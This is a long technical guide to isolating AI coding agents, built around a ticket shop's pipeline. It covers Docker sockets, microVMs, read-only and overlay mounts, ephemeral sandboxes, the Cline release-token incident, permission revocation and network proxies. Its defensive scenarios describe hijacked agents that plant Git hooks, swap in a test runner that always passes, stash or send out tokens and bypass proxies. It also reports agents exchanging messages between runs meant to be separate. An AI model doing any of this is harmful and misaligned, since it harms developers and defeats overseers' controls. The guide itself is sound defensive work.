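A virtual machine also hides what happens inside it. Many companies install software that monitors every process on an employee's computer. Anthropic found that such software showed Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, only as a single opaque process. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but they can't use them for live monitoring. A firm that depends on such software needs another way to monitor activity inside virtual machines before it moves agents into them.

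### Building images without the host's Docker socket

Suppose the new date library needs a system package that the ticket shop's image lacks. The agent has to edit the Dockerfile, the recipe for the image, then rebuild the image and run the tests in it. The build requires a Docker engine, which must not be the host's.

Mounting the host's Docker socket in the agent's container lets `docker build` work as it does on a laptop, but it effectively gives the agent root on the host. The daemon starts whatever container the caller describes, including one with access to all the host's files.

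Mounting the Docker socket read-only stops the agent from deleting or replacing the socket file, but the agent can still connect to the socket and send commands, which the daemon carries out as usual.

Docker Sandboxes runs a private Docker engine inside each microVM. The agent uses the normal Docker commands, reads any build error and tries again at once. It can even start a privileged container, because that gives it power only over a virtual machine in which it already has `sudo`. The exception is local MCP servers that the operator registers through Docker's MCP gateway. According to Docker, these run on the host, outside the microVM, so any container they start uses the host's Docker engine. An operator who installs one has to trust it like any other program on the host.

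A private engine also adds delay and network traffic, since each new sandbox may have to download and unpack the same images again. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid this in sandboxes that run several containers side by side. The host keeps one copy of the image files and shares it read-only with each sandbox, where a small program in the guest presents the files to the container software as a ready-to-use image. The sandbox can then get those images without network access or a password for the image store.

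The alternative is a service on the host that builds images for the agent. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a benchmark of how well models can build other AI agents. The model writes a Dockerfile and a small server program, then asks the service to build and run them. The model never contacts the Docker daemon, and the host offers it only four functions: a health check, submitting the work, deploying it, and checking the deployment's status.

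A build service gives the agent much narrower access than the Docker socket does, but the service must restrict what it accepts. A Dockerfile contains commands, so the build runs code that the agent wrote. The service should choose the build options itself, refuse extra privileges and keep secrets out of the build. If the build runs on the host's ordinary Docker engine, the agent's commands reach the host's kernel, even if the agent itself works in a microVM. Running builds in a separate virtual machine avoids that.

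A build service is probably enough for a team that changes its image a few times a year. It also suits runners that cannot start virtual machines, a common limitation when the runner is itself a rented virtual machine. An agent that builds images in every job is better off with a private engine, because debugging a build is slow when each attempt goes through a service.

### Is a hardened container enough?

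Sekaran and Selajev, who work at Docker, recommend containers for pipeline jobs and short runs in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, and microVMs for autonomous agents that need `sudo`, a private Docker engine or a workspace that lasts. Their recommendation of containers is notable because the article promotes the microVM product. The advice does not settle the ticket shop's case, because its agent is autonomous and also runs as a short pipeline job.

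Supporters of hardened containers can point out that agents do much of their damage without escaping. A separate kernel would not have stopped the PocketOS agent from finding and using its token. If a developer's agent works on one project, on a machine that holds nothing else of value, an attacker gains little by breaking out of the container.

Convenience also matters, because people skip controls that are too much trouble. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community and university forums, so the exact share is unreliable. But somebody who uses no sandbox gains far more from a container they will use than from a microVM they won't set up.

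The argument for giving every agent its own kernel starts from Podala Narasimha's pessimistic assumption that once a prompt injection succeeds, the attacker chooses everything the agent does next. The user's good intentions then offer no protection. The ticket shop trusts its developers, but its agent also reads issues from strangers. Having one trusted user is therefore safe only if the text the agent reads is also trustworthy, which it rarely is for a coding agent that installs public packages.

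That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how much a separate kernel reduces the risk. Podala Narasimha reports no attack rates or overheads. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers, but leaves open how they compare with other controls that share the host's kernel, such as the sandbox built into macOS. Nobody in this debate has measured how often a hijacked agent escapes a well-configured, fully patched container.

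Whether an agent needs its own kernel seems to depend more on what the host's kernel protects than on how trustworthy the user is. If a team rents a fresh virtual machine for each job and keeps no secrets on it, the job already has its own kernel, and an agent gains little by escaping its container. Adding a microVM inside that machine would take a good deal of work for a small benefit. But if the team uses one permanent runner that also holds the deployment key and runs other jobs, a single kernel flaw exposes the key and all the jobs. The agent should then have its own kernel, especially if the team takes weeks to install patches.

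Anthropic isolates agents differently across its products. claude.ai uses gVisor because many customers share the servers. Claude Code runs on developers' computers in a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. This sandbox starts quickly and relies partly on the developer's ability to judge commands. Cowork's users often cannot judge commands, so Anthropic runs that agent's work in a full virtual machine.

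### Where should the agent loop run?

The loop that calls the model can run inside the sandbox with the agent's commands, or it can run outside and send only the commands in. In the setups that Anthropic's deployment guide describes, all of Claude Code runs inside the sandbox.

Cowork also began with the agent loop inside its virtual machine. Claude worked there as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside could grant an exception. Claude Code's optional sandbox is weaker in this respect because a process outside it decides whether to restrict each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unconfined.

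When Cowork's virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside. It judges the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some needed access to databases or other programs on the user's computer.

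Anthropic's judgement is reasonable for shell commands, but it depends on every risky tool running in the virtual machine. An agent loop on the host can usually read files and start programs there. If a developer adds a file-editing tool and forgets to run it in the virtual machine, the model's requests to that tool take effect on the host, without the virtual machine's protection. Local MCP servers on the host are a deliberate exception, and Anthropic lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

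Moving the loop out of the guest also improves security. Code that gains root in the guest cannot alter a loop on the host, or the loop's logs, without first escaping the guest. The loop's keys and conversation records can also stay outside it.

Running the whole agent inside the sandbox is simpler for the ticket shop, because if a pipeline job fails to start, nobody is waiting for Claude to explain why. If the shop later builds its own agent loop outside the sandbox, that program should have no option to run commands on the host, regardless of model output or user requests.

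## What do read-only mounts protect?

A separate kernel doesn't protect files that the operator gives to the agent. The ticket shop's agent needs the repository whether it runs in a container or a microVM. If the sandbox shares the host's copy with write access, the agent can wreck that copy without escaping the sandbox. A read-only mount lets the agent read the files but not change them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them, the agent did real harm or somebody demonstrated an attack. Of these, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved harm that nobody could fully undo. People post about disasters more than successes, so these shares don't show how often agents do damage, but they give a rough idea of what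 a read-only mount could prevent. It can't stop a leak. It is also awkward to use inside the project, where the agent is supposed to write, and only 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project.

### The container's files and the host's files

The hardened command for the date repair includes `--read-only`, yet the agent can still edit the repository. The option covers only the container's root filesystem, which holds the programs, libraries and settings that come from the image. The repository is a bind mount, a host directory made visible inside the container, and it has its own setting. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, a bind mount is writable unless the operator adds `readonly`:

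```bash
--mount type=bind,src=/srv/repos/tickets,dst=/source,readonly
```

With a read-only root filesystem, the agent can't replace the compiler or the test runner during its run. The image is safe either way, because Docker stores each container's changes in a separate writable layer. For an agent that runs as user 10001 in a container the pipeline will delete, `--read-only` adds fairly little protection. Ordinary permissions already keep that user from changing most system folders, so the option mainly protects folders that the image's builder left writable by mistake.

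A read-only bind mount usually matters more, since it protects files that outlast the container. `--mount` is a better way to write it than the older `--volume`, because if somebody misspells the host path, `--volume` creates an empty directory there, while `--mount` stops with an error.

### How the kernel refuses a write

Suppose the agent's editor tries to open `/source/src/dates.py` for writing so it can save a change. The kernel finds the path's mount and checks two flags, one on the mount and one on the filesystem that stores the data. According to Linux man-pages' *mount(2)*, writing is possible only if neither flag is set to read-only. Here the mount's flag is set to read-only, so the editor gets the error "Read-only file system" and the file doesn't change. Root gets the same error, even with the `DAC_OVERRIDE` capability, because this check is separate from file permissions.

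A process needs the `SYS_ADMIN` capability to remount the directory as writable. Docker withholds this capability by default, but `--privileged` grants it. An agent with `sudo` in a virtual machine can change the guest's mounts, so the host has to enforce read-only access when it shares the directory.

The read-only flag applies to the mount, not to the files, so host programs can still change the files, and the agent sees each change. If the operator also mounts the same directory as writable, the agent can change the files through that mount.

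A read-only mount can also contain another mount that is still writable. Kubernetes (2024) gives the example of a host folder, `/mnt`, with a network drive attached at `/mnt/my-nfs-server`. A container that receives `/mnt` read-only can't write to the folder itself but can still write to the drive. Kubernetes 1.30 added an option, `recursiveReadOnly`, that makes inner mounts read-only too. Docker tries to do this automatically, but on Linux kernels older than 5.12 it can't and leaves them writable. Adding `bind-recursive=readonly` to the mount makes Docker report an error on such a kernel instead.

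A read-only mount protects files only if the kernel enforces the restriction correctly. It would not have stopped Copy Fail, which needed only a readable file.

### Where the agent can write

A build needs somewhere to write temporary files, even when everything else is read-only. The simplest option is a tmpfs, a filesystem that exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops. Anthropic's sample command mounts a 100 MB tmpfs at `/tmp` and a 500 MB one at the agent's home folder. Both are marked `noexec`, which stops programs from running directly from those folders. This may break builds that compile a test program into `/tmp` and then run it, so the ticket shop should test the setting first.

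An overlay makes a read-only directory look writable. It combines a lower layer, which holds the original files, with an upper layer, which starts empty and receives the changes. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes how BranchFS, a filesystem for agents, does this. When the agent first changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the upper layer and uses the copy from then on. When the agent reads a file, BranchFS looks in the upper layer first and falls back to the original. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the upper layer so that the original doesn't reappear.

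Copying whole files takes little time and disk space for source code, but much more for a large database file in which the agent changes one line. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), a design built on gVisor, reduces this overhead where the host's filesystem lets two files share disk space until one of them changes. Sandlock can provide an overlay without root because its supervisor redirects writes to an upper directory. According to Wang and Zheng, the operator can apply the captured changes when the sandbox exits, discard them, or keep them for later.

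### One edited file in three layouts

Suppose the shop keeps a checkout of its code at `/srv/repos/tickets`, and the repair comes down to one line in `src/dates.py`.

If the shop mounts the checkout with write access, the host's file changes as soon as the agent saves it. Docker Sandboxes calls this a direct mount. It suits a developer who wants to watch the edits in an editor and correct the agent as it works. But a bad command also takes effect immediately and can destroy work not committed to Git. Anthropic's Cowork offers a mount mode that allows writing but not deletion, which would stop the agent from removing a file, though presumably not from overwriting it. The hardened command instead limits the loss by giving the agent a copy in a job directory.

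Docker Sandboxes' clone mode mounts the host's checkout read-only and makes a private Git clone inside the virtual machine. When the agent edits `src/dates.py` in the clone and commits the change, the host's file stays the same. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* gives the commands for retrieving the change. Running `git fetch` on the host copies the agent's commits into the host's repository but leaves the working files alone. Somebody can then compare the agent's branch with the main one. The host's `dates.py` changes only when somebody checks out or merges the agent's branch.

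Clone mode has some practical drawbacks. A clone contains only committed work, so the agent starts without the developer's uncommitted edits. Similarly, `git fetch` retrieves only what the agent has committed, and it works only while the sandbox is running. Deleting the sandbox deletes anything left in the clone.

For the overlay layout, the host can set up the two layers before it starts the container:

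```bash
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/srv/repos/tickets,upperdir=/srv/jobs/4127/upper,workdir=/srv/jobs/4127/scratch \
  /srv/jobs/4127/merged
```

The container receives the `merged` directory with write access. When the agent saves `src/dates.py`, the new version goes to `/srv/jobs/4127/upper/src/dates.py`, and the original doesn't change. After the agent stops, a reviewer looks through `upper`, copies the one good file into the checkout and deletes the rest. Nobody should edit the original checkout during the run, because Linux doesn't define what the agent would then see.

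The overlay records every change, including changes to files that Git ignores. That makes the review more complete but noisier, since a test run may leave hundreds of cache files. The reviewer should compare the directories as plain files rather than run Git inside `merged`, because the agent may have changed the Git settings there, and those settings can name programs for Git to run.

YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, extends the overlay idea by holding back all changes until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots so the agent can see what each command did and undo it. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and interrupted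 the user less often. The designers built the test of side effects themselves, and it had only 11 tasks. Even so, one review at the end should cause less approval fatigue than a prompt before every step.

Clone mode seems the best default for the ticket shop, because the shop's code is text in Git and the developers already know how to review a branch. An overlay is better for projects with large binary files, or when the operator wants to see everything the agent changed.

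### Files that run after the agent has stopped

A writable checkout remains risky after the sandbox is gone, because some files in it are programs that other software starts automatically. Docker lists several kinds:

| File the agent could change | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Git hooks, in `.git/hooks/` | When somebody commits, pushes or uses certain other Git commands |
| Pipeline files, such as `.github/workflows/` | When somebody pushes the change |
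| Build files, such as `Makefile` or `package.json` | During a build or an installation |
| Editor tasks, such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | Sometimes as soon as somebody opens the project |
| Settings for AI agents, such as `.claude/settings.json` | When somebody starts the agent |

Suppose a planted instruction leads the ticket shop's agent to add a Git hook while it fixes the date test. The hook does nothing inside the sandbox. The next morning, a developer commits something unrelated in the same checkout, and Git runs the hook under the developer's account, with access to their SSH keys and cloud credentials. In a pipeline, the delay may be only seconds. If the next step holds the deployment key and runs the build script from the agent's directory, any code the agent added to that script can use the key.

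In one of the three early flaws that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code, a repository's settings file defined a command that ran at startup.

Docker advises treating a checkout that an agent has edited like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. That means reading the changes before committing, building or opening the project in an editor. `git diff` doesn't show Git hooks, so checking its output isn't enough.

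In clone mode, the agent's hooks stay in the sandbox, because Git doesn't copy hooks when it fetches commits. A merge can still bring in the other files in the table if the agent committed them. Clone mode therefore gives the shop time to notice a bad build script, but someone has to review the changes before merging them.

An operator can also make part of a writable tree read-only by mounting the sensitive folder again, as read-only, over the original. Docker's command-line agent similarly has a writable working directory and a read-only configuration folder, but Docker notes that a configuration file kept inside the working directory stays writable. Protecting files one by one has the same weakness as a list of forbidden commands, because somebody has to think of every file. The agent also legitimately needs to edit some of these files. The date repair, for example, might involve changing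 a version number in a build file.

The other option is to restrict what leaves the sandbox. In an example workflow from Docker (2026), the job that opens the pull request accepts changes only to files under `src/`. That rule would allow the fix to `dates.py` and block a new pipeline file, but it would also block the changed version number.

### A read-only file is still readable

Many projects keep passwords for local testing in a file called `.env`, which developers tell Git to ignore so that it never reaches the shared repository. This doesn't stop an agent in the sandbox from reading the file. Even in clone mode, where the private clone doesn't contain `.env`, the agent can open it through the separate read-only mount, which covers the entire checkout.

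Docker guarantees that in clone mode, credentials in the repository's `.git/config` stay on the host. That seems to mean only that the clone doesn't inherit them, because Docker also says that everything under the repository's root is readable in the sandbox, which includes `.git/config`.

Anthropic lists other files to remove before mounting a code directory, even read-only. They include package registry tokens in `.npmrc` and `.pypirc`, private keys ending in `.pem` or `.key`, and service account files for Google Cloud. Its suggested remedy is to copy only the source files the agent needs. If the shop prefers to mount the whole checkout, it can hide a single file by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over it:

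```bash
--mount type=bind,src=/dev/null,dst=/source/.env,readonly
```

This doesn't help if somebody committed the password and later deleted it, because the old version is still in the Git history. The shop should replace such a password in any case.

A fresh checkout from the Git server avoids much of the problem because it never contained the ignored files. Docker Sandboxes can work this way, with no host directory attached. The ticket shop's pipeline probably starts from a fresh checkout already, so the main risk is any secret that an earlier step of the job writes to disk. Real credentials belong outside the sandbox, where a proxy can add them to the agent's requests.

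### Links that lead somewhere else

Rules about folders assume that a file's path shows where the file is. Links break that assumption.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path. Suppose the shop allows mounts only from `/srv/repos`, and somebody puts a link there to a home directory. If the program that enforces the rule checks only the link's own path, it approves the mount and exposes the home directory. Anthropic therefore stresses that a program must follow symbolic links before it checks the path. NanoClaw, which runs agents in containers, finds the real path first, rejects it if it matches a blocked name such as `.ssh` or `.env`, and then checks that it lies in an allowed folder. NanoClaw makes the mount read-only unless both the request and the rule for that folder allow writing.

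The agent can create symbolic links too. Inside the sandbox, a link to `/etc/passwd` leads to the sandbox's own file, but if a reviewer copies the link to the host, it leads to the host's file. A tool that copies changes back to the host should therefore refuse links that point outside the project, or at least show them to the reviewer as links.

A hard link is harder to detect, because it is a second name for the same file and has no target to follow. Some package managers use hard links to save disk space, so a library in the ticket shop's checkout may be the same file that several other projects use. With a direct mount, an agent that edits the library changes it for all of them. Docker warns that its file access rules don't catch this, since they check only the path inside the workspace. A read-only mount stops the edit but still lets the agent read the file. An overlay also protects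 the original, because the agent's first write creates a separate copy. Before using a direct mount, the shop can run `find . -type f -links +1` to list the files that have more than one name.

### GitHub's read-only view of the runner

A pipeline job often installs its tools before the agent starts. At the ticket shop, an earlier step might install a particular version of Python and a few system libraries. An agent in an ordinary container would not have access to them. GitHub could have reinstalled everything inside the container, but that would have repeated the set-up and required its firewall to allow more download sites.

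GitHub instead mounts the runner's entire filesystem read-only inside the container, at `/host`. It then covers selected paths with empty tmpfs layers and starts the agent in a chroot, so the agent sees `/host` as the root directory. The agent can run the version of `python3` that the earlier step installed, at its usual path, but can't alter it.

The covers work because a mount hides whatever was already in the folder. If GitHub mounts an empty tmpfs over a folder of cloud credentials, the agent sees an empty folder. The credentials are still underneath, but removing the cover requires the same `SYS_ADMIN` capability as remounting. The Docker socket is a single file, so GitHub covers it with `/dev/null`.

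According to GitHub's *Security Architecture* page for Agentic Workflows, many coding agents expect full access to the host and break in a simple container. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* adds that the agent can use anything the job has installed without extra mounts, which saves a lot of work.

GitHub's descriptions differ on how much the agent can access. Its engineers describe a filesystem that is read-only apart from the covered paths. The Agentic Workflows documentation says that only some system folders are read-only and that the agent can write to the home directory and `/tmp`. GitHub's *Security Architecture* page for the firewall program that sets up these mounts warns that the agent can read `.ssh` and `.aws` in the home directory. The accounts may describe different versions, so an operator should check how the installed version behaves.

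Many tools keep both their passwords and their settings in the home directory. If the agent can write there, it can change how a later step of the same job behaves, just as it could by editing a build script. The firewall page recommends keeping secrets in environment variables instead of files. But GitHub's configuration guide describes passing all of the job's environment variables to the agent, and if a job does this, the agent can read those secrets too.

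With GitHub's method, the agent can read anything nobody thought to cover. If the shop adds a tool that stores its token in a new folder, the agent can read the token from the first run, and no error will alert anyone.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes the opposite approach for Claude Code on Linux. The sandbox mounts only the paths on a list, so a command that looks for cloud credentials gets "No such file or directory". If a needed path is left off the list, a tool or library is missing and the build fails, so somebody notices. The list applies only to commands that run in the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool runs outside it, so the setup needs a second list that blocks the tool from reading the same credentials.

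GitHub's method suits a rented runner that starts clean for each job, because few secrets accumulate there. On a permanent runner with years of configuration files, mounting only what the agent needs is safer, though the first few builds will probably fail.

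## What does deleting the sandbox after each run achieve?

Deleting the sandbox after each run stops leftovers from affecting the next run, provided they were all inside the sandbox. A sandbox that exists for only one task or session is called ephemeral. GitHub's read-only view of the runner works best on a machine that starts clean for every job, and an ephemeral sandbox gives operators the same clean start elsewhere.

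### The date repair from start to deletion

The ticket shop's sandbox starts from an image that the hardened command calls `ticketshop/build-agent:7`. The `7` is a label, and anyone who can publish to the shop's image store can move it to a different image. The shop can instead pin the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, as Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox does. A digest shows that the image hasn't changed since the shop pinned it, but not that it was sound to begin with. SLSA's *Build Env Track Basics*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering, addresses that with a signed record of how the image was made.

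The pipeline then puts a fresh clone of the repository in `/srv/jobs/4127` and issues the credentials for the run. Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived tokens that only the intended service accepts. Anthropic gives each Cowork session a token with reduced rights and can revoke it without affecting the user's own token. The ticket shop might issue a token that only allows downloads of its private packages and expires after 30 minutes.

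The agent works until it finishes or reaches a time limit. When the container's first process ends, the kernel kills all the others, so nothing in the container can alter the files while the pipeline collects them. The pipeline copies out a patch and a test report, revokes the token and deletes the rest. The `--rm` option in the hardened command deletes the container but leaves the job directory, which is a bind mount. A short script can do the whole clean-up:

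```bash
cleanup() {
  revoke-token "$TOKEN_ID"
  docker rm --force job-4127
  rm -rf /srv/jobs/4127
}
trap cleanup EXIT
```

Here `revoke-token` stands for whatever command the shop's package store provides, and the shop would add `--name job-4127` to the hardened command. `trap` makes the shell run the clean-up when the script ends, even after an error. The clean-up won't run if the runner loses power, so the token also needs an expiry time, and a daily job should delete old directories.

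### What deletion ends and what it can't undo

Suppose a planted instruction leads the agent to leave a program running in the background, replace the test runner with one that always passes, and save the package token in its home folder. The next job would inherit all of this on a permanent machine that isn't cleaned up. Deleting the sandbox and its job directory removes it. Deletion also cleans up after ordinary runs, which leave behind old versions of tools and leave tokens in configuration files.

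The false test runner can still do harm before the deletion, because it makes the agent's patch appear to pass. The pipeline should therefore repeat the tests in a second, fresh sandbox, using a test runner that the agent could not have changed.

Deleting the sandbox can't bring back data that has left it. If the agent sent the package token to an outside address, the token will still work there until it expires or somebody revokes it. Deletion also doesn't undo changes to other systems, so it would not have restored the PocketOS database.

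### A release token at Cline

A disposable job can also harm a more important one through something they share. In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the job ran in an ephemeral environment and had no permission to push code.

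Cline's issue-sorting agent shared a build cache with the nightly release job. A build cache stores downloaded packages and intermediate results so later jobs can start faster. An attacker who took over the agent could plant files in the cache. The release job, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline's software, would then load those files and run the attacker's code.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until Khan made it public on 9 February. The company then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, so the exposed token still worked even though the management page showed no active tokens. On 17 February, someone used it to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed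 another, harmless program. Cline released a corrected version about eight hours later.

Rizwan explains how the cache could expose the token but doesn't trace the theft. Either way, deleting the job's environment protected neither the cache nor the token. Cline no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials and has given up long-lived npm tokens. When it revokes a credential, it now tests the credential instead of relying on a management page.

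GitHub has since stopped certain runs started by untrusted events from writing to its cache, though they can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This may not help the ticket shop, because its agent starts after a developer pushes code, which GitHub treats as a trusted event, but then reads issues from strangers. The shop should therefore let a job without an agent fill the cache from the main branch and give the agent read-only access. If the agent needs to write to a cache, it should have a separate one that the pipeline deletes with the sandbox.

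### Other things that survive

The pipeline should use a new clone for every run and delete it afterwards, because a writable checkout can carry altered Git hooks and build files into later work.

Artifacts are files, such as compiled programs, that a job saves for people or later jobs. The pipeline can compute each artifact's digest and sign it together with the run's number, using a key kept outside the sandbox. The next job then rejects any file that doesn't match. A signature shows which run produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the pipeline would sign a hijacked agent's output too. The shop should build its releases from reviewed source code in a separate job rather than ship a program that the agent compiled. Test reports and other minor artifacts can expire after a week or so.

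Many agents also keep notes for later sessions. Claude Code, for example, reads `CLAUDE.md` when it starts. If a planted instruction gets into such a file, the agent loads it in every new session. Anthropic expects that classifiers that check this material at start-up will need to become more common. For the ticket shop, it is simpler to take the notes from the main branch at the start of each run and discard the agent's changes unless a developer accepts them in review. An agent that needs a private memory should have a separate one for each project, with entries that expire.

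Services outside the sandbox keep whatever the agent writes to them. In July 2026, agents used a shared, writable package service to exchange messages between OpenAI test runs that were meant to be separate, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A run that only downloads packages should have read-only access to the package store. A run that has to upload something should get its own upload area, which other runs can't read and the pipeline empties afterwards.

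Some links between a sandbox and its host are easy to overlook. For some agents, Docker Sandboxes shares a store of skills (reusable instructions and tools for agents) with the host by default, even when the operator mounts no project folder. Programs in a local sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard, so Docker advises users who have run untrusted code to check the clipboard before pasting.

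### What SLSA asks of a build platform

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a build process resists tampering. SLSA's *Build* describes levels from 0 to 3. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the software was built. At level 2, a hosted platform signs that record. Level 3 adds isolation between builds, even within the same project.

The full SLSA specification defines this isolation. The platform must create an ephemeral environment for each build, and no build may affect the environment of a later one. Builds that run at the same time must not be able to influence each other, for example through shared memory. No build may read the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance. A build must also be unable to put false entries in a cache that another build uses, so the output must be identical with or without the cache. Cline's setup would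 have failed the cache requirement, even though the agent's environment was ephemeral.

Level 3 protects a well-intentioned build from outside interference, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a risky build. It also doesn't require the platform to cut off network access. If the ticket shop's agent follows a planted instruction and compiles a harmful program, a level 3 platform can produce accurate provenance for it. The record would help an investigator find the run, but it wouldn't make the program any safer.

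### How long "ephemeral" lasts

Products that offer disposable sandboxes delete them at different times. Docker's *Local vs cloud* shows that even one company's products differ.

| Sandbox | When it ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | At the end of the session | The product's memory |
| Fresh runner for each pipeline job | At the end of the job | Caches, artifacts and changes to services |
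| Local Docker sandbox | When the user removes it | Directly mounted files and the shared skills store |
| Docker cloud sandbox | When its timer expires, if the user chose deletion | Separate cloud volumes |

A local Docker sandbox keeps its files across restarts until somebody deletes it with `sbx rm`. If an agent alters a tool on Friday and the developer resumes the sandbox on Monday, the altered tool is still there. On a long project, this saves the agent from reinstalling everything, but it removes most of the protection of a fresh start.

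A cloud sandbox expires after an hour by default, but expiry may not delete it. According to Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes*, the service stops sandboxes that it can resume later and deletes the others. Users can set a timer of up to 24 hours and choose to have the sandbox deleted instead of stopped. Moving a sandbox between a laptop and the cloud copies its files and keeps the original, so any credential saved in a file then exists in both places.

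One sandbox per session suits claude.ai, where a user may ask several questions about the same file. It is riskier for an agent that takes requests from many people. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox kept across users can carry planted text or altered files from one session to another. The ticket shop should use one sandbox per job, because fixing a broken build doesn't require anything left over from the previous one.

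### Access that outlasts its purpose

Even in a short-lived sandbox, an agent can keep access it no longer needs. The date repair might use the package token for the first two minutes and then run for another twenty. This can happen in Docker's cloud sandboxes because, as Docker notes, the user can't change a sandbox's credentials, tools or network policies after launch.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes ending each permission as soon as the step that justified it is over. Its design, Portico, places a monitor between the agent and its tools. Before the run, people write a task contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each permission, and what is always forbidden.

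In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it finds that the setting also affects a second file, it requests access to that file. The monitor checks the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, the permitted actions and the current step. Once the tests pass, the monitor withdraws the handle. The agent retains the file's name and what it read there, but can't open the file again without a new grant.

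The agent can't prolong or end a permission by saying whether it has finished. The monitor relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it started itself or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both finished all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, Portico always blocked it and the other version always allowed it. In six scripted cases where permission to write had expired, Portico blocked every write and the other version allowed them all. A follow-up with a live model had the same result for file changes, Git changes and network requests.

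Those results confirm that revocation works as designed. They don't show how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work, because the tests set up the misuse. The main tests also used one fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B.

Agents completed fewer tasks with revocation. On a set of coding tasks that often required extra access, they completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico, compared with 180 under a fixed allowlist. Without the option to request more access, they completed 21%. In another 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, 31 succeeded with revocation and all 42 without it. Some contracts ended access too early or gave the agent no way to regain it, and some agents failed to ask again. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could matter more to a small company than the failed runs.

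Portico also works only if every action passes through the monitor. An agent with an ordinary shell could bypass the monitor and open a file even after the file's handle had expired.

The ticket shop can get part of the benefit without Portico by splitting the job between two containers. The first has the package token and installs the new date library. The pipeline then revokes the token and starts a second container, where the agent makes the repair using the installed files. If the agent needs another package, it has to request a new installation step. That would be tiresome for exploratory work but should rarely matter for a date test.

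### The cost of starting afresh

Each new sandbox has to start, load its software and fetch its inputs. Starting a new pod, the basic unit Kubernetes uses to run containers, adds about a second (Kubernetes, 2026). Loading packages can add several more, as the Readie measurements showed. A person waiting for an agent's reply notices this delay, but it matters little for the ticket shop's evening repair because nobody is waiting for the result.

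A pre-warmed pool removes most of the wait by preparing sandboxes before they are needed. In Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the operator describes the sandbox in a template, and the system keeps copies running so that a new session receives one within milliseconds. Google Cloud says its version starts sandboxes in under a second, up to 90% faster than a cold start.

Idle sandboxes use memory that the operator pays for. The operator can instead save a prepared sandbox as a snapshot and restore it on demand, which uses storage and adds a short delay. According to tianpan.co's blog post *The warm sandbox pool* (2026), restoring the virtual machine itself takes a few milliseconds, while the complete operation takes about 300 milliseconds at one provider.

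The operator also has to guess demand. If a bad library release breaks 20 builds at once and the pool holds 5 sandboxes, the other 15 wait for a cold start.

A pool keeps the benefits of deletion only if each sandbox is deleted after one run. The operator should also prepare the sandboxes before any untrusted text or credentials enter them, because every copy restored from a snapshot contains whatever the original held. When the image gets a security patch, the operator has to replace the waiting sandboxes and snapshots too.

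Slow builds are a harder problem for the ticket shop than slow starts. Without a cache, each run downloads the same packages and repeats the same compilation. A read-only cache saves most of that time, but the next run can't reuse any work that the current run adds.

Deletion also destroys evidence, so the pipeline has to export its logs first. After its incident, Cline could check every release from the previous two months against its code history and workflow records because those records were stored outside the disposable job. If a run looks suspicious, the ticket shop should revoke the run's credentials at once but keep the stopped container and job directory for a few days. To allow this, the hardened command has to omit `--rm` and leave deletion to the clean-up script.

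## How does a network proxy control what an agent can reach?

Deleting a sandbox can't recall data the agent has already sent out, so the operator has to control connections while the agent runs. The usual tool is a network proxy, a program outside the sandbox that controls which hosts the agent's programs may contact. The ticket shop's hardened command cuts the agent off from the network completely, but the date repair needs access to at least the model provider and the shop's private package store. The proxy allows the connections the repair needs and blocks all others.

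### Making the proxy the only way out

Operators usually point programs at a proxy with the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. Common tools such as curl, pip, npm and git use them, but Anthropic's deployment guide notes that some programs don't, including Node.js's built-in `fetch()` in its default configuration. On an ordinary container network, a program that ignores the variables connects to the internet directly. A hijacked agent can also clear them before it runs a command. Operators therefore need a separate control to block connections that bypass the proxy.

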